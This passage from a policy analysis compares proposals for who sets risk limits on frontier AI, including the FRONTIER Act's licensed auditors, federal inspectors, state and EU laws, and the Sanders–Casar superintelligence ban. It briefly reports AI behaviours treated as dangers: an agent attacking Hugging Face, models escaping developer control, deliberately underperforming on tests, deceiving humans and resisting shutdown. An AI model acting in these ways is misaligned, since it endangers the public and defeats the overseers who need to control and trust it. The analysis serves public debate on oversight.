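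| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government | Government evaluators inside the company | The Commerce Secretary |
| MONITOR Act | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Independent verification organisations | No release without approval |
| American AI Security Act | The Commerce Department, with defence and security officials | The NSA | No release until the developer follows the NSA's recommendations, unless the review runs late |

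Most of these plans name the body that should set the limit but leave the limit itself for later. Under ARI's blueprint, for example, each developer that has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year and uses enough computing power would still write its own safety framework. The framework would have to cover five areas, including biological and other weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and state the test results at which the company must act. The regulator would then decide whether the framework is good enough. In each review, it could raise the minimum standard but could not let the public's margin of safety fall below its level at the previous review. This partly answers the argument that developers know their models best, because they could contribute their knowledge while the regulator made the final decision.

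Anthropic's draft bill puts figures on how severe a harm must be but is vague about how likely it must be. As Baker Botts describes it, government could block a model only if the danger was foreseeable and close at hand. The danger would have to be damage above $1 billion, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's own escape. The model in the example could cause ten thousand times the required damage, but lawyers could argue for months over whether a one-in-a-thousand chance makes that "foreseeable".

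The draft is also much narrower than the principles Amodei published in an essay a few weeks later. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile column, he would let government block training, internal use and commercial release whenever the risk is unacceptable. He would leave the states largely free to pass stronger laws, whereas the draft would override some state laws. Common Dreams reports that Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, praised the essay but told readers to judge Anthropic by its lobbying. Bullock said the company had supported exactly one federal bill, which contained none of the essay's sensible ideas.

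OpenAI's position is less clear. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on 2 June, is a blueprint for a federal law. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's commentary of the same title (2026), the blueprint's most important requirements are evaluations for severe risks, comparable transparency reports, outside audits and a "procurement gate", presumably a condition that models must meet before government buys them. The commentary adds that OpenAI would also write recent state laws, including California's Senate Bill 53, into federal law. If the federal version still let developers choose their own thresholds, government would enforce the limit without setting it. Companies that do not need government customers could also ignore a procurement gate. RAND lists a programme of this kind, which would authorise developers for federal use, as one of four possible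 ways to enforce AI security.

### Inspectors inside the company

ARI, the SAFE AI Act and *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* would all place federal examiners inside the companies. ARI borrows the idea from the Federal Reserve, which keeps standing teams of supervisors for the largest banks. In ARI's example, a fictional developer called Unicorn notifies the government 45 days before it starts using a new model internally. It does so through its resident examiners, who have known about the model for months. A second team then comes from a national laboratory to test the model. These specialists test for the same kind of danger at every developer, so they can compare companies, which no single company can do.

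The two teams would catch different failures. The team testing the model can find that it crossed a threshold and the developer did nothing, while the on-site examiners can find that the developer never ran a test. An examiner who arrives only for the release might miss both failures.

Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. Capacity is a problem for government too. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which ARI's blueprint relies on for technical analysis, receives $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

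Inspection also has to start before a model is released. The agent that attacked Hugging Face in July was a research model, so a limit that applied only to public releases would not have covered it. The proposals from ARI and Amodei, like the SAFE AI Act, cover a company's internal use of its models. The Act would also let the Commerce Department's centre cap how fast a developer's models gain new capabilities, and in effect ban fully automated AI research, as Hashim and colleagues point out. Amodei suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help to develop its successors. Andrew Yoon of the research group CivAI told TechCrunch, as quoted by Common Dreams, that this pace is too fast and would still let the industry come dangerously close to full recursive self-improvement.

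### What happens when officials are slow or unsure

Any power to block a model needs a rule for what happens until a decision is made. Under Cantwell's principles and the MONITOR Act, the developer must wait to release the model. Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA would have 30 days for its review and could take 30 more, but the developer could go ahead if the NSA missed the deadline. A slow agency would therefore hold up the developer under the first rule and leave the public exposed under the second. In the illustrative calculation, blocking a safe model costs society up to $8 billion, though much of that benefit may be delayed rather than lost, while wrongly releasing a model could cost $10 trillion. Waiting is the less costly mistake where harm on that scale is a real possibility, which is probably not the case for most models.

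ARI combines the two rules. If officials and a developer disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, work stops until they settle the dispute. Named senior officials could also issue an emergency order against a danger that the standards' writers had not foreseen. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the officials asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. A one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster might fail that test, so most of the protection would have to come from the ordinary standards.

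None of these plans was law in early December 2026. Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats from January, but Wiblin points out that a bill needs 60 votes to get past a filibuster, and 67 in the Senate and 290 in the House to override a presidential veto. Even under the SAFE AI Act, which Hashim and colleagues consider the strongest of the three bills they compare, most measures would not take effect until 18 months after it passed.

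The US government already delays releases without a public limit. President Trump's executive order of June asks developers to give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release, and officials test them against criteria the White House keeps secret. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, lists a nineteen-day shutdown of Anthropic's frontier models among the early results. She accepts that a security review before release is reasonable in principle, but wants published thresholds, fixed deadlines and someone accountable for the decision. The argument from consent gives little support to a secret limit, because voters cannot hold officials to a standard they have never seen. Supporters of government limits therefore share some of the Cato Institute's complaints.

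### The comparison with nuclear material and pathogens

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* compares AI with nuclear material and deadly pathogens, which the United States does not let companies secure or handle however they choose. The Department of Energy sorts nuclear facilities into hazard categories, and the CDC, the national public health agency, sets biosafety levels for laboratories. Each category or level has its own safeguards. Under the framework, federal agencies would have six months to publish a similar scale for AI, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) likewise groups frontier AI with civilian nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research as "security-critical" sectors. KSL's *Can we keep AI from risking national security?* (2026)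 covers the ATOMIC Act, an AI bill that Representative Celeste Maloy introduced in August.

The comparison holds on the question of who should set the acceptable risk. A reactor operator knows its plant better than any inspector does, and a virologist knows her laboratory, but neither may decide how much danger the neighbours should live with. The same reasoning applies to an AI company and its models. The practice of requiring stricter safeguards for greater hazards also carries over well, since RAND's security levels and the companies' own frameworks already work that way.

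It is much weaker on measurement. An inspector can weigh plutonium, and physicists know what a given amount can do, but there is no equivalent measure of a model's ability to help a terrorist. Testers have to look for that ability, and they may miss a skill that a clever user finds a month later. The Institute for Security and Technology objects that OpenAI's blueprint relies on evaluation methods, measures of loss of control and a body of certified assessors that do not exist yet. The same objection applies to most of the plans in the table, and a six-month deadline for a hazard scale looks optimistic.

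Unlike uranium, a model's weights can also be stolen without anything going missing, because a thief can copy them and leave the original untouched. When a kilogram of uranium is stolen, careful accounting can reveal the loss. Pathogens are the closer parallel here, because someone who steals a small sample can grow more.

The biggest difference is the purpose of the work. Biosafety rules exist to keep a pathogen inside the laboratory, whereas an AI company contains a model only during training and testing, then sells access to millions of people. Biosafety levels are therefore a fair guide to containing a model during research, but little help in deciding whether to release it. Car regulation may be a better guide to release, since cars are also useful products that can kill bystanders. According to the Associated Press, a federal agency crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets national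 safety standards.

De Mooy prefers to compare AI models with encryption, which is also useful to both sides and easy to copy. Export rules have long stated the key length, in bits, above which controls apply, so companies know their obligations while the government keeps its assessment methods secret. She suggests publishing a similar threshold for AI, such as the ability to carry out cyberattacks unaided. However, officials would have to test a model to learn whether it had crossed that threshold, whereas they can tell a key's length from the design.

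## The case for company plans checked by licensed auditors

Some people would split the job of setting risk limits, because a developer that sets its own limit judges its own work, and a regulator that sets the limit must judge technology that other people built and understand better. Developers would write the safety plans, independent verification organisations (IVOs) would judge them, and government would license the IVOs and keep the power to stop a model in an emergency.

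Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed this model and promotes it to lawmakers, gives speed as its main reason. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law, so there is little point in writing perfect rules and freezing them. The law would instead state a goal, and competing IVOs would work out how to test for it. If someone found a better test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon, an IVO could adopt it at once.

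IVOs might also find it easier to hire experts than the Commerce Department's small testing centre does, because they could charge fees to companies that spend billions. They could also bring in specialists, such as microbiologists, for parts of an assessment that their own staff could not do.

Splitting the job would also leave less power in any one place. A company could not approve its own plan. An official who disliked a model's political answers could not declare the developer's safety plan inadequate, because an IVO would make that judgement.

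### The FRONTIER Act

The fullest version of this plan is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican with a graduate degree in AI, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House in July. A developer's duties would grow with its size. Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, said not every AI developer should face the same rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

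| Developer | Size test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations (single calculations) | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor each year to check compliance; report on risks from internal use |
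| Very large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the past 36 months | Hire an IVO to assess whether the safeguards are adequate |

A company enters a higher tier only if it meets both the spending and revenue thresholds. An independent start-up that had spent $12 billion on AI but sold nothing would therefore be an ordinary frontier developer, with no duty to write a framework or hire an auditor. It would have to publish a report on its model only when it released the model to customers. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so it could not close this gap by regulation.

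The bill deals with catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a disaster. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. It must also happen in one of three ways:

- The model helps someone to develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
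- Without meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

A fall in share prices does not count as damage to property. A million small frauds would probably not count either, even if they cost the victims more than $1 billion in total, because no single incident would be large enough.

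The definition partly blocks the argument that a model adds little risk because similar models already exist. A developer can disregard information that the public can find elsewhere in much the same form, but not if the only other source is another AI model. But help with a weapon counts only if it is "not publicly available", and a lawyer might argue that a rival's chatbot has made it publicly available.

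The bill requires a large developer to explain in its framework how it protects its unpublished weights from unauthorised changes or transfer. If the developer learns that someone has gained unauthorised access to them, it must tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The bill does not specify which attackers the protection should stop, so a framework designed for RAND's SL2 and one designed for SL4 could both contain the required explanation. Any stricter demand would have to come from the department's regulations or from an IVO.

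### Who would set the level of risk

Congress would provide a formula. A developer's safeguards would be adequate if they ensured that a model's anticipated benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of each. That is still a long way from a usable limit, partly because nobody has a reliable way to weigh a possible medical breakthrough against a possible pandemic. Several people would have to turn the formula into decisions:

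1. The developer chooses the risk thresholds it will use to tell whether a model could cause a catastrophe.
2. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security sets minimum requirements for the developers' frameworks.
3. Each organisation that wants to become an IVO sends the under secretary a plan describing its tests and methods. The under secretary may license it only if every element of the plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses satisfy the formula.
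4. A very large developer hires one of the licensed IVOs, which reports at least every six months on whether the developer's safeguards are adequate.

In effect, the IVO would set the acceptable level of risk for the largest companies, within the range of methods the under secretary was willing to license. In the earlier example, a release would bring society $8 billion of benefits but might cause $10 trillion of harm. An IVO that put the chance of disaster at 0.05 per cent would calculate an expected loss of $5 billion and approve the safeguards, while one that put it at 0.1 per cent would calculate $10 billion and reject them. If the under secretary had licensed both, the developer could hire the first.

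Companies in the middle tier would have much more freedom. Their frameworks would have to meet the minimum requirements, but the yearly auditor would check only whether a company had substantially complied with its own framework, not whether the framework's thresholds were sensible.

The public would have some influence through Congress, which would choose the formula. But voters who thought an IVO was too lenient could not remove it. They would have to pressure the under secretary, whom the Secretary of Commerce appoints.

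### When an IVO finds a problem

Suppose an IVO finds that a developer could not stop its new model from copying itself to outside servers. The IVO sends its report, with recommended corrections, to the developer and the under secretary at the same time. The developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or will do about the problem, and the IVO then has seven days to judge whether that is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must send the under secretary the IVO's judgement and publish a redacted copy of the report.

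The bill does not clearly require the developer to make the correction. The government could fine a developer up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an IVO, refusing the IVO access or missing a deadline, but the list of violations does not include inadequate safeguards. The under secretary would have to write rules about "circumstances mandating corrective action", and those rules might close this gap or leave most of it open. Fathom supports the bill but wants government to have more ways to make companies fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent.

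If the IVO concludes that the risk is imminent, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. The Secretary could also do this to a frontier developer of any size without waiting for an IVO. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after making a new finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, the order would also cover later models trained largely on the suspended model's output, so the developer could not get around it through distillation.

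The bill does not make clear how close a disaster would have to be. It calls a catastrophic risk imminent if the risk is "present or impending". Because the bill defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a disaster, a Secretary could argue that a model with a small but material chance of causing one poses a "present" risk from the day it exists. On that reading, the Secretary could set a limit for every frontier model. A court might well prefer a narrower reading, in which the disaster itself has to be near.

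Much of this procedure addresses the Cato Institute's complaints about unchecked power. To make an order final, the Secretary would have to give written reasons, publish the order (with redactions if necessary) and defend it in court if the developer sued. No other federal official, including the president, could use any other route to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. But no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, unless the developer had a constitutional claim. A mistaken order could therefore keep a model out of use for 45 days without court review.

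### Where the bill stands

The bill had not become law by early December 2026. LegiScan's legislative record, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), shows that the House sent it to two committees on 23 July. In September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and thought Congress could combine the bill with others for a December vote, as Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

Democrats then won control of both chambers, and Trahan began rewriting the bill. The original version would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. An outline Trahan released on 19 November would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would also expand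 incident reporting and require disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

If the present Congress does not pass the bill, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it after the new Congress begins in January. Frank Pallone, a Democrat, is in line to chair the main committee responsible for it (Keith, *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*, 2026). At a panel on 1 December, a Utah legislator and a privacy advocate both doubted that a comprehensive AI law would pass within a year (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

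Assessments would take time to begin even if Congress passed the bill immediately. The under secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. The largest developers would then have a year to hire an IVO, starting when the first IVO with room for a client was licensed. If the bill became law in January 2027, that deadline would probably fall in the second half of 2028.

### State and European laws

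California's Senate Bill 53 rests on similar reasoning. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law and argues that early rules may entrench bad policy, while delay may leave people exposed to serious harm. The law makes companies disclose the evidence behind the precautions they choose, and it gives public bodies powers to check their claims. Part of its purpose is to collect evidence for better laws later.

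New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's Senate Bill 315 follow a similar approach. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists all three state laws as targets of the original FRONTIER Act's limits on the states.

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and its voluntary Code of Practice gives them a way to show that they comply.

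| Law or proposal | Who chooses the limit | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| California's Senate Bill 53 | The developer, in its published framework | The state attorney general, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Senate Bill 315 | The developer, on California's model | State authorities |
| EU AI Act | The developer in the first instance; the act requires it to assess and reduce systemic risks but sets no numerical limit | The European Commission, which can impose fines and restrict or withdraw a model |
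| EU Code of Practice | The developer, by defining its own criteria for acceptable risk | Nobody directly; the Commission enforces the act behind it |
| FRONTIER Act (original bill) | The developer, within federal minimum requirements; an IVO judges the largest companies' safeguards | The US attorney general, participating state attorneys general and, in an emergency, the Secretary of Commerce |

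The security rules are just as open-ended. California requires a developer to describe how it protects unreleased weights from people inside and outside the company. The EU act requires an "adequate level" of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Code of Practice is more specific. A developer that signs it must aim to stop insiders, outside attackers not working for a state, and any other attackers it expects. The first two groups roughly match RAND's SL3. None of the three texts expressly requires protection against foreign intelligence agencies, which belong to SL4 and SL5.

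Developers thus choose the initial limit under every arrangement in the table. The FRONTIER Act would mainly add an outsider with a duty to say when the largest companies' safeguards are too weak. If Trahan's changes became law, a state could ask for more than that. Somebody would then have to decide which state laws are "more protective". Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) raises this question, and the outline may not settle it.

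### Auditors who depend on their clients

An auditor has a reason to please the company that chooses and pays it. Keith reports that Utah's lawmakers are trying to solve this problem before they decide whether to make AI audits compulsory. The problem could be worse for IVOs than for most auditors because they would have few possible clients. If an IVO worked for two developers and one left after a critical report, the IVO could lose half its income.

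Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat similarly chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested an alternative in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. Under the old system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Auditors in the new system reported far more truthfully, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

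The FRONTIER Act has some of these protections. The under secretary could order a new assessment to check an IVO's findings and would have to write rules on conflicts of interest. A company could not make its yearly compliance auditor's pay depend on the audit's result. But developers would still choose their own IVOs. Congress could fix that quite easily by having the under secretary assign the IVOs and pay them from a fund that all the largest developers contribute to.

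Even with random assignment, an IVO's leniency toward its client would be harder to show than an auditor's was in Gujarat. A second inspector there could repeat a measurement and compare it with a legal limit, but two honest IVOs might examine the same model and disagree about the chance of a disaster.

Fathom expects the threat of losing a licence to keep IVOs honest. The under secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards. The IVO could keep its licence if it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. This gives IVOs a strong reason to report what they find. But catastrophes are rare, so a lenient IVO could stay in business for years before anyone noticed. Lesser incidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face, might expose some lenient IVOs sooner.

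Victims of a disaster would have little hope of suing the IVO. The bill protects licensed IVOs from liability unless their wilful misconduct caused a death or serious physical injury, and the victim would have to prove this by "clear and convincing evidence". Without some protection, a single disaster could bankrupt an IVO, and few organisations would want the work. But this protection also means that an IVO that was merely careless would pay victims nothing.

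Independent experts may also be hard to find. Since finishing work on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Another writer works at Transluce, one of OpenAI's outside assessors. This suggests that companies, evaluators and policy researchers are hiring from the same small group of people, though there is nothing improper about it.

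### Methods that do not exist yet

Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade association, told the panel in December that lawmakers first have to define what an AI audit would measure and against which standards. He suggested borrowing from established bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. That could work for well-understood tasks, such as checking who has access to a model's weights. It would help much less in determining whether a model might deceive its developer, because researchers still disagree about how to test for that.

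If the under secretary applied the FRONTIER Act's licensing test literally, perhaps no organisation would qualify, because nobody can yet ensure that a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The duty to hire an IVO would then never take effect, since its start date is counted from the first licence. The under secretary could instead read the test loosely and license organisations whose methods were merely the best available, but the public might then overestimate what a good report shows.

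Auditors could state how much confidence their work deserves, so that a short audit with limited access need not be presented as proof that a model is safe. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute proposed four AI Assurance Levels for this purpose in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). They range from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checking that should work even if the company tries to deceive its auditors. A law could start with the lower levels and require higher ones as models became more dangerous and auditing methods improved.

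However, an assurance level describes how thorough an audit was, not how much risk is acceptable. A thorough auditor could establish with great confidence that a company was following its plan, even if the plan was bad.

### Good compliance with a weak plan

If a company promises in its framework to strengthen its security only after somebody steals a model, it can leave its security unchanged until then, and an auditor can truthfully report full compliance. The White House Accord has this weakness, and so would the FRONTIER Act's yearly compliance audit if it stood alone.

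Penalties could encourage weak plans. If a company must pay up to $1 million a day for breaking its own plan, its lawyers will prefer promises that are easy to keep. The company could also loosen an existing promise, as long as it still met the minimum requirements and published a justification within 30 days of any significant change.

The bill would have IVOs assess whether the largest companies' safeguards are adequate. This is an improvement, because an IVO could reject the plan to wait for a theft even if the company followed it perfectly. IVOs would not assess smaller developers' safeguards this way, so the under secretary would have to rule out bad plans through the minimum requirements. Stricter requirements would give the government a larger role in setting the acceptable level of risk.

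Government can still set the limit on risk when licensed auditors do the checking. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act, for example, would have IVOs check models against a federal regulator's standard. The choice between the two bills depends largely on whether anyone can write a standard precise enough that different IVOs would reach the same answer. If someone can, government could publish it and leave the IVOs to check the facts. Otherwise, each IVO would have to decide how much danger the public should accept, and it would have little more democratic authority to do so than the company it was checking.

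## The case that no risk now on offer is acceptable

A limit on risk is useful only if someone can tell whether a new model stays within it. Opponents of further frontier AI development argue that nobody can do this for superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than people at most kinds of thinking. They say that choosing whether companies, regulators or auditors set the limit would not help, because none of them can estimate the risk well enough to accept it on other people's behalf.

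The burden of proof would therefore fall on the developers, who would have to show that the risk is low before they continue. AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio have called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable. A draft bill from Bernie Sanders's Senate office (2026) quotes their statement.

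### What the safety frameworks leave out

The most detailed argument about the missing evidence comes from Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns against building superintelligence, published it in 2025 as the authors' own view. They read the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, in versions dating from December 2023 to March 2025, and looked for answers to four questions:

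- How likely is the company to overlook a dangerous capability when it decides what to test for?
- How likely are its tests to miss a capability that the model has?
- How likely is it that the company can't provide adequate safeguards?
- How much risk remains after all the safeguards?

None of the five frameworks sets out a way to put probabilities on any of this. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a new model has a dangerous ability. There is a 10 per cent chance that the company never thought of testing for it, a 10 per cent chance that a test misses it, and a 10 per cent chance that the safeguards fail even when the company knows about it. All three steps work in 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 of cases, or about 73 per cent, so the ability stays unguarded about 27 per cent of the time. A company that lists its tests and safeguards without estimating how often they fail can't tell whether its own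 figure is 27 per cent or 0.27 per cent.

Collman and colleagues give several reasons to expect failures. A test can prove that a model has an ability, but not that it lacks one. A capable model might also do badly on purpose. OpenAI's 2023 framework called for new tests whenever effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) had more than doubled, but Collman and colleagues object that a dangerous ability could appear after a smaller increase.

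Google DeepMind's framework starts from the foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm and works back to the minimum abilities it would need. One objection is that there may be no single minimum. A model could help to engineer a pathogen because it has deep practical knowledge of biology, because it can learn any skill, or because it plans and delegates well. A test of biological knowledge could miss a model with one of the other abilities.

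Their best example is Anthropic's framework, which left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because the company did not yet understand the danger well enough. In the same framework, Anthropic promised to make a compelling case that no threat outside its evaluations posed a substantial risk. It could hardly make that case about a danger it said it did not yet understand well enough.

The authors say older industries handle such gaps differently. Oil companies investigate near misses partly to find hazards that nobody had recorded. Management must then either explicitly accept each hazard or plan a remedy. NASA often publishes its estimate of the chance of a catastrophic failure, along with the level of risk at which it would halt.

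Companies have since revised their frameworks, and by the end of 2025 several covered misalignment or loss of control. OpenAI now also plans for any one of its protections to fail, which is closer to the humility the authors wanted. These changes answer parts of the criticism, but they still do not require a full estimate of the risk. OpenAI's safety reviews can approve a model without estimating the total risk, and signatories of the European Code of Practice can set themselves criteria that are not probabilities.

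That is a serious gap, but an unknown risk is not necessarily a high one. Collman and colleagues think a disaster on the scale of human extinction is very likely if frontier research continues, but they mostly assert this, and they point out that readers can reject it and still accept their criticism of the frameworks. They also concede that the numbers they ask for might be guesses. Publishing those guesses would at least let outsiders dispute them.

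### Russell's comparison with Russian roulette

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said in an Associated Press article carried by WPXI that AI companies are telling everyone there is a good chance that human life ends if they succeed in building superintelligence. He compared this to playing Russian roulette.

A person playing Russian roulette with one bullet in a six-chamber revolver has about a 17 per cent chance of dying. The same article reports that in 2025 Amodei put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at 25 per cent. The two figures are not quite comparable, because Amodei's phrase could include outcomes much milder than extinction. But a developer of superintelligence would be risking everyone's life, while a Russian roulette player usually risks only his own.

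Russell's comparison makes it hard for a company to call the risk small if its own chief executive thinks it is large. The company would have to argue that stopping is even worse, which is roughly what Amodei does. The comparison is less informative about the next model, because Amodei's figure is a guess about the whole future of AI. A developer could reply that most models along the way are harmless and that it will stop before the dangerous one. That reply depends on recognising the dangerous model in time, using the tests that Collman and colleagues distrust.

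Some employees of the companies share this worry. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), the bill's supporters include Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Scholz, speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the present path.

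### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The bill's sponsors are Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Sanders introduced it in the Senate on 23 September 2026 as S. 5493, and Casar introduced it in the House the next day as H.R. 10538, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The bill sets different rules for three kinds of AI system.

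| System | How the bill identifies it | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI | Training used at least 10²⁵ operations; the head of a new department would adjust this figure every year | A pause, followed by government approval for each model |
| AI with "superintelligence precursor characteristics" | It can, for example, help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans or modify its own functions | A ban |
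| Artificial superintelligence | It surpasses human cognitive abilities across most domains, or could destroy or disempower humanity | A permanent ban |

The sponsors narrowed their definition of superintelligence before introducing the bill. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. A model that merely equalled people at many kinds of office work might have met that definition. The later wording, in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, requires a system to exceed human performance across most domains. Both versions also cover a system that could overthrow the US government, even if it were poor at everything else.

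The ban on precursors could matter sooner than the ban on superintelligence. Casar said the bill targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. But Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists deceiving humans as a precursor, and Collman and colleagues note that researchers have already caught current models doing that. Read broadly, the bill could therefore ban models that millions of people use. Casar says it would not pause all AI and that he looks forward to medical breakthroughs, so he presumably intends a narrower reading.

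A new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, with a scientific advisory board, would enforce these rules. Developers would submit plans to the department before starting work and need its approval before releasing a model. It would monitor frontier systems for as long as they exist, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities (such as resisting a shutdown command) and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that the department could order a company to disconnect a system from the internet or disable it.

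People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could be banned from the industry for ten years. A company could lose its assets and intellectual property, and could also face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains this as forced dissolution and the loss of the company's charter.

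The pause would last until the department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. Until then, according to The Standard, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one. The bill's compute threshold is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's, so the pause would cover more models. A president or Senate could prolong the pause by leaving the department's posts empty. Read literally, the rule against modifying models might stop a developer from repairing a dangerous one, but the sponsors plan to have the department supervise such repairs, which suggests they do not intend this.

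The bill remained in committee and had little chance of passing in 2026. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised its sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted a "more measured approach". Irreplaceable, a new group that wants to halt all frontier development, began a campaign in December costing at least $1 million. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, told the Associated Press that a pause would give Congress time to write good laws. Wiblin expects "ban superintelligence" to become the main slogan after another shocking incident because it is easy to explain.

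### Whether a pause would help authoritarian states

Amodei rejected a pause in the November essay that set out his principles for legislation. In the passage that Common Dreams quotes, he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever stopped believing that AI could be safe.

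One company can pause for a short time. OpenAI halted its most capable models for eleven days in September, and Amodei says Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. A long halt that binds every company is much harder. President Trump told the United Nations in September, "We will only encourage superintelligence". He seemed to mean AI in general, but he would probably still veto the bill. The likely veto is a good reason to expect the bill to fail, but it has little bearing on whether the bill is right.

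The argument about rival countries is stronger. If the United States stopped and China did not, China could catch up, and the world would still face whatever danger superintelligence brings. The bill is open to this objection because its domestic pause would begin before any treaty existed. It would also require the government to seek international agreements and use export controls to limit development elsewhere, but neither is certain to work. Casar acknowledges that some people in the industry oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement.

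Yet the companies' leaders have said they might stop if others did. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too, according to Bernie Sanders's Senate office (*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). In February, Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on a similar condition. If they meant it, they object only to stopping alone, and the answer would be an agreement that each side can check. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, has called for an agreement with basic inspections.

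It matters a great deal whether a democracy or a dictatorship builds superintelligence first if the developer can control it, but it matters little if, as Collman and colleagues expect, nobody can. The race would also be less useful if the leader could not protect its work. Wiblin considers it entirely possible that China is already stealing American model weights, in which case faster American progress would help China too. Amodei's reply is therefore strong against a pause in one country but much weaker against a verified pause in all countries, and it relies on his belief that safe development is possible.

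### The cost of delay

People may die because a medicine that AI would have helped discover arrives later. The pause would not withdraw models already on sale, so people would lose only the benefits that better models would have added.

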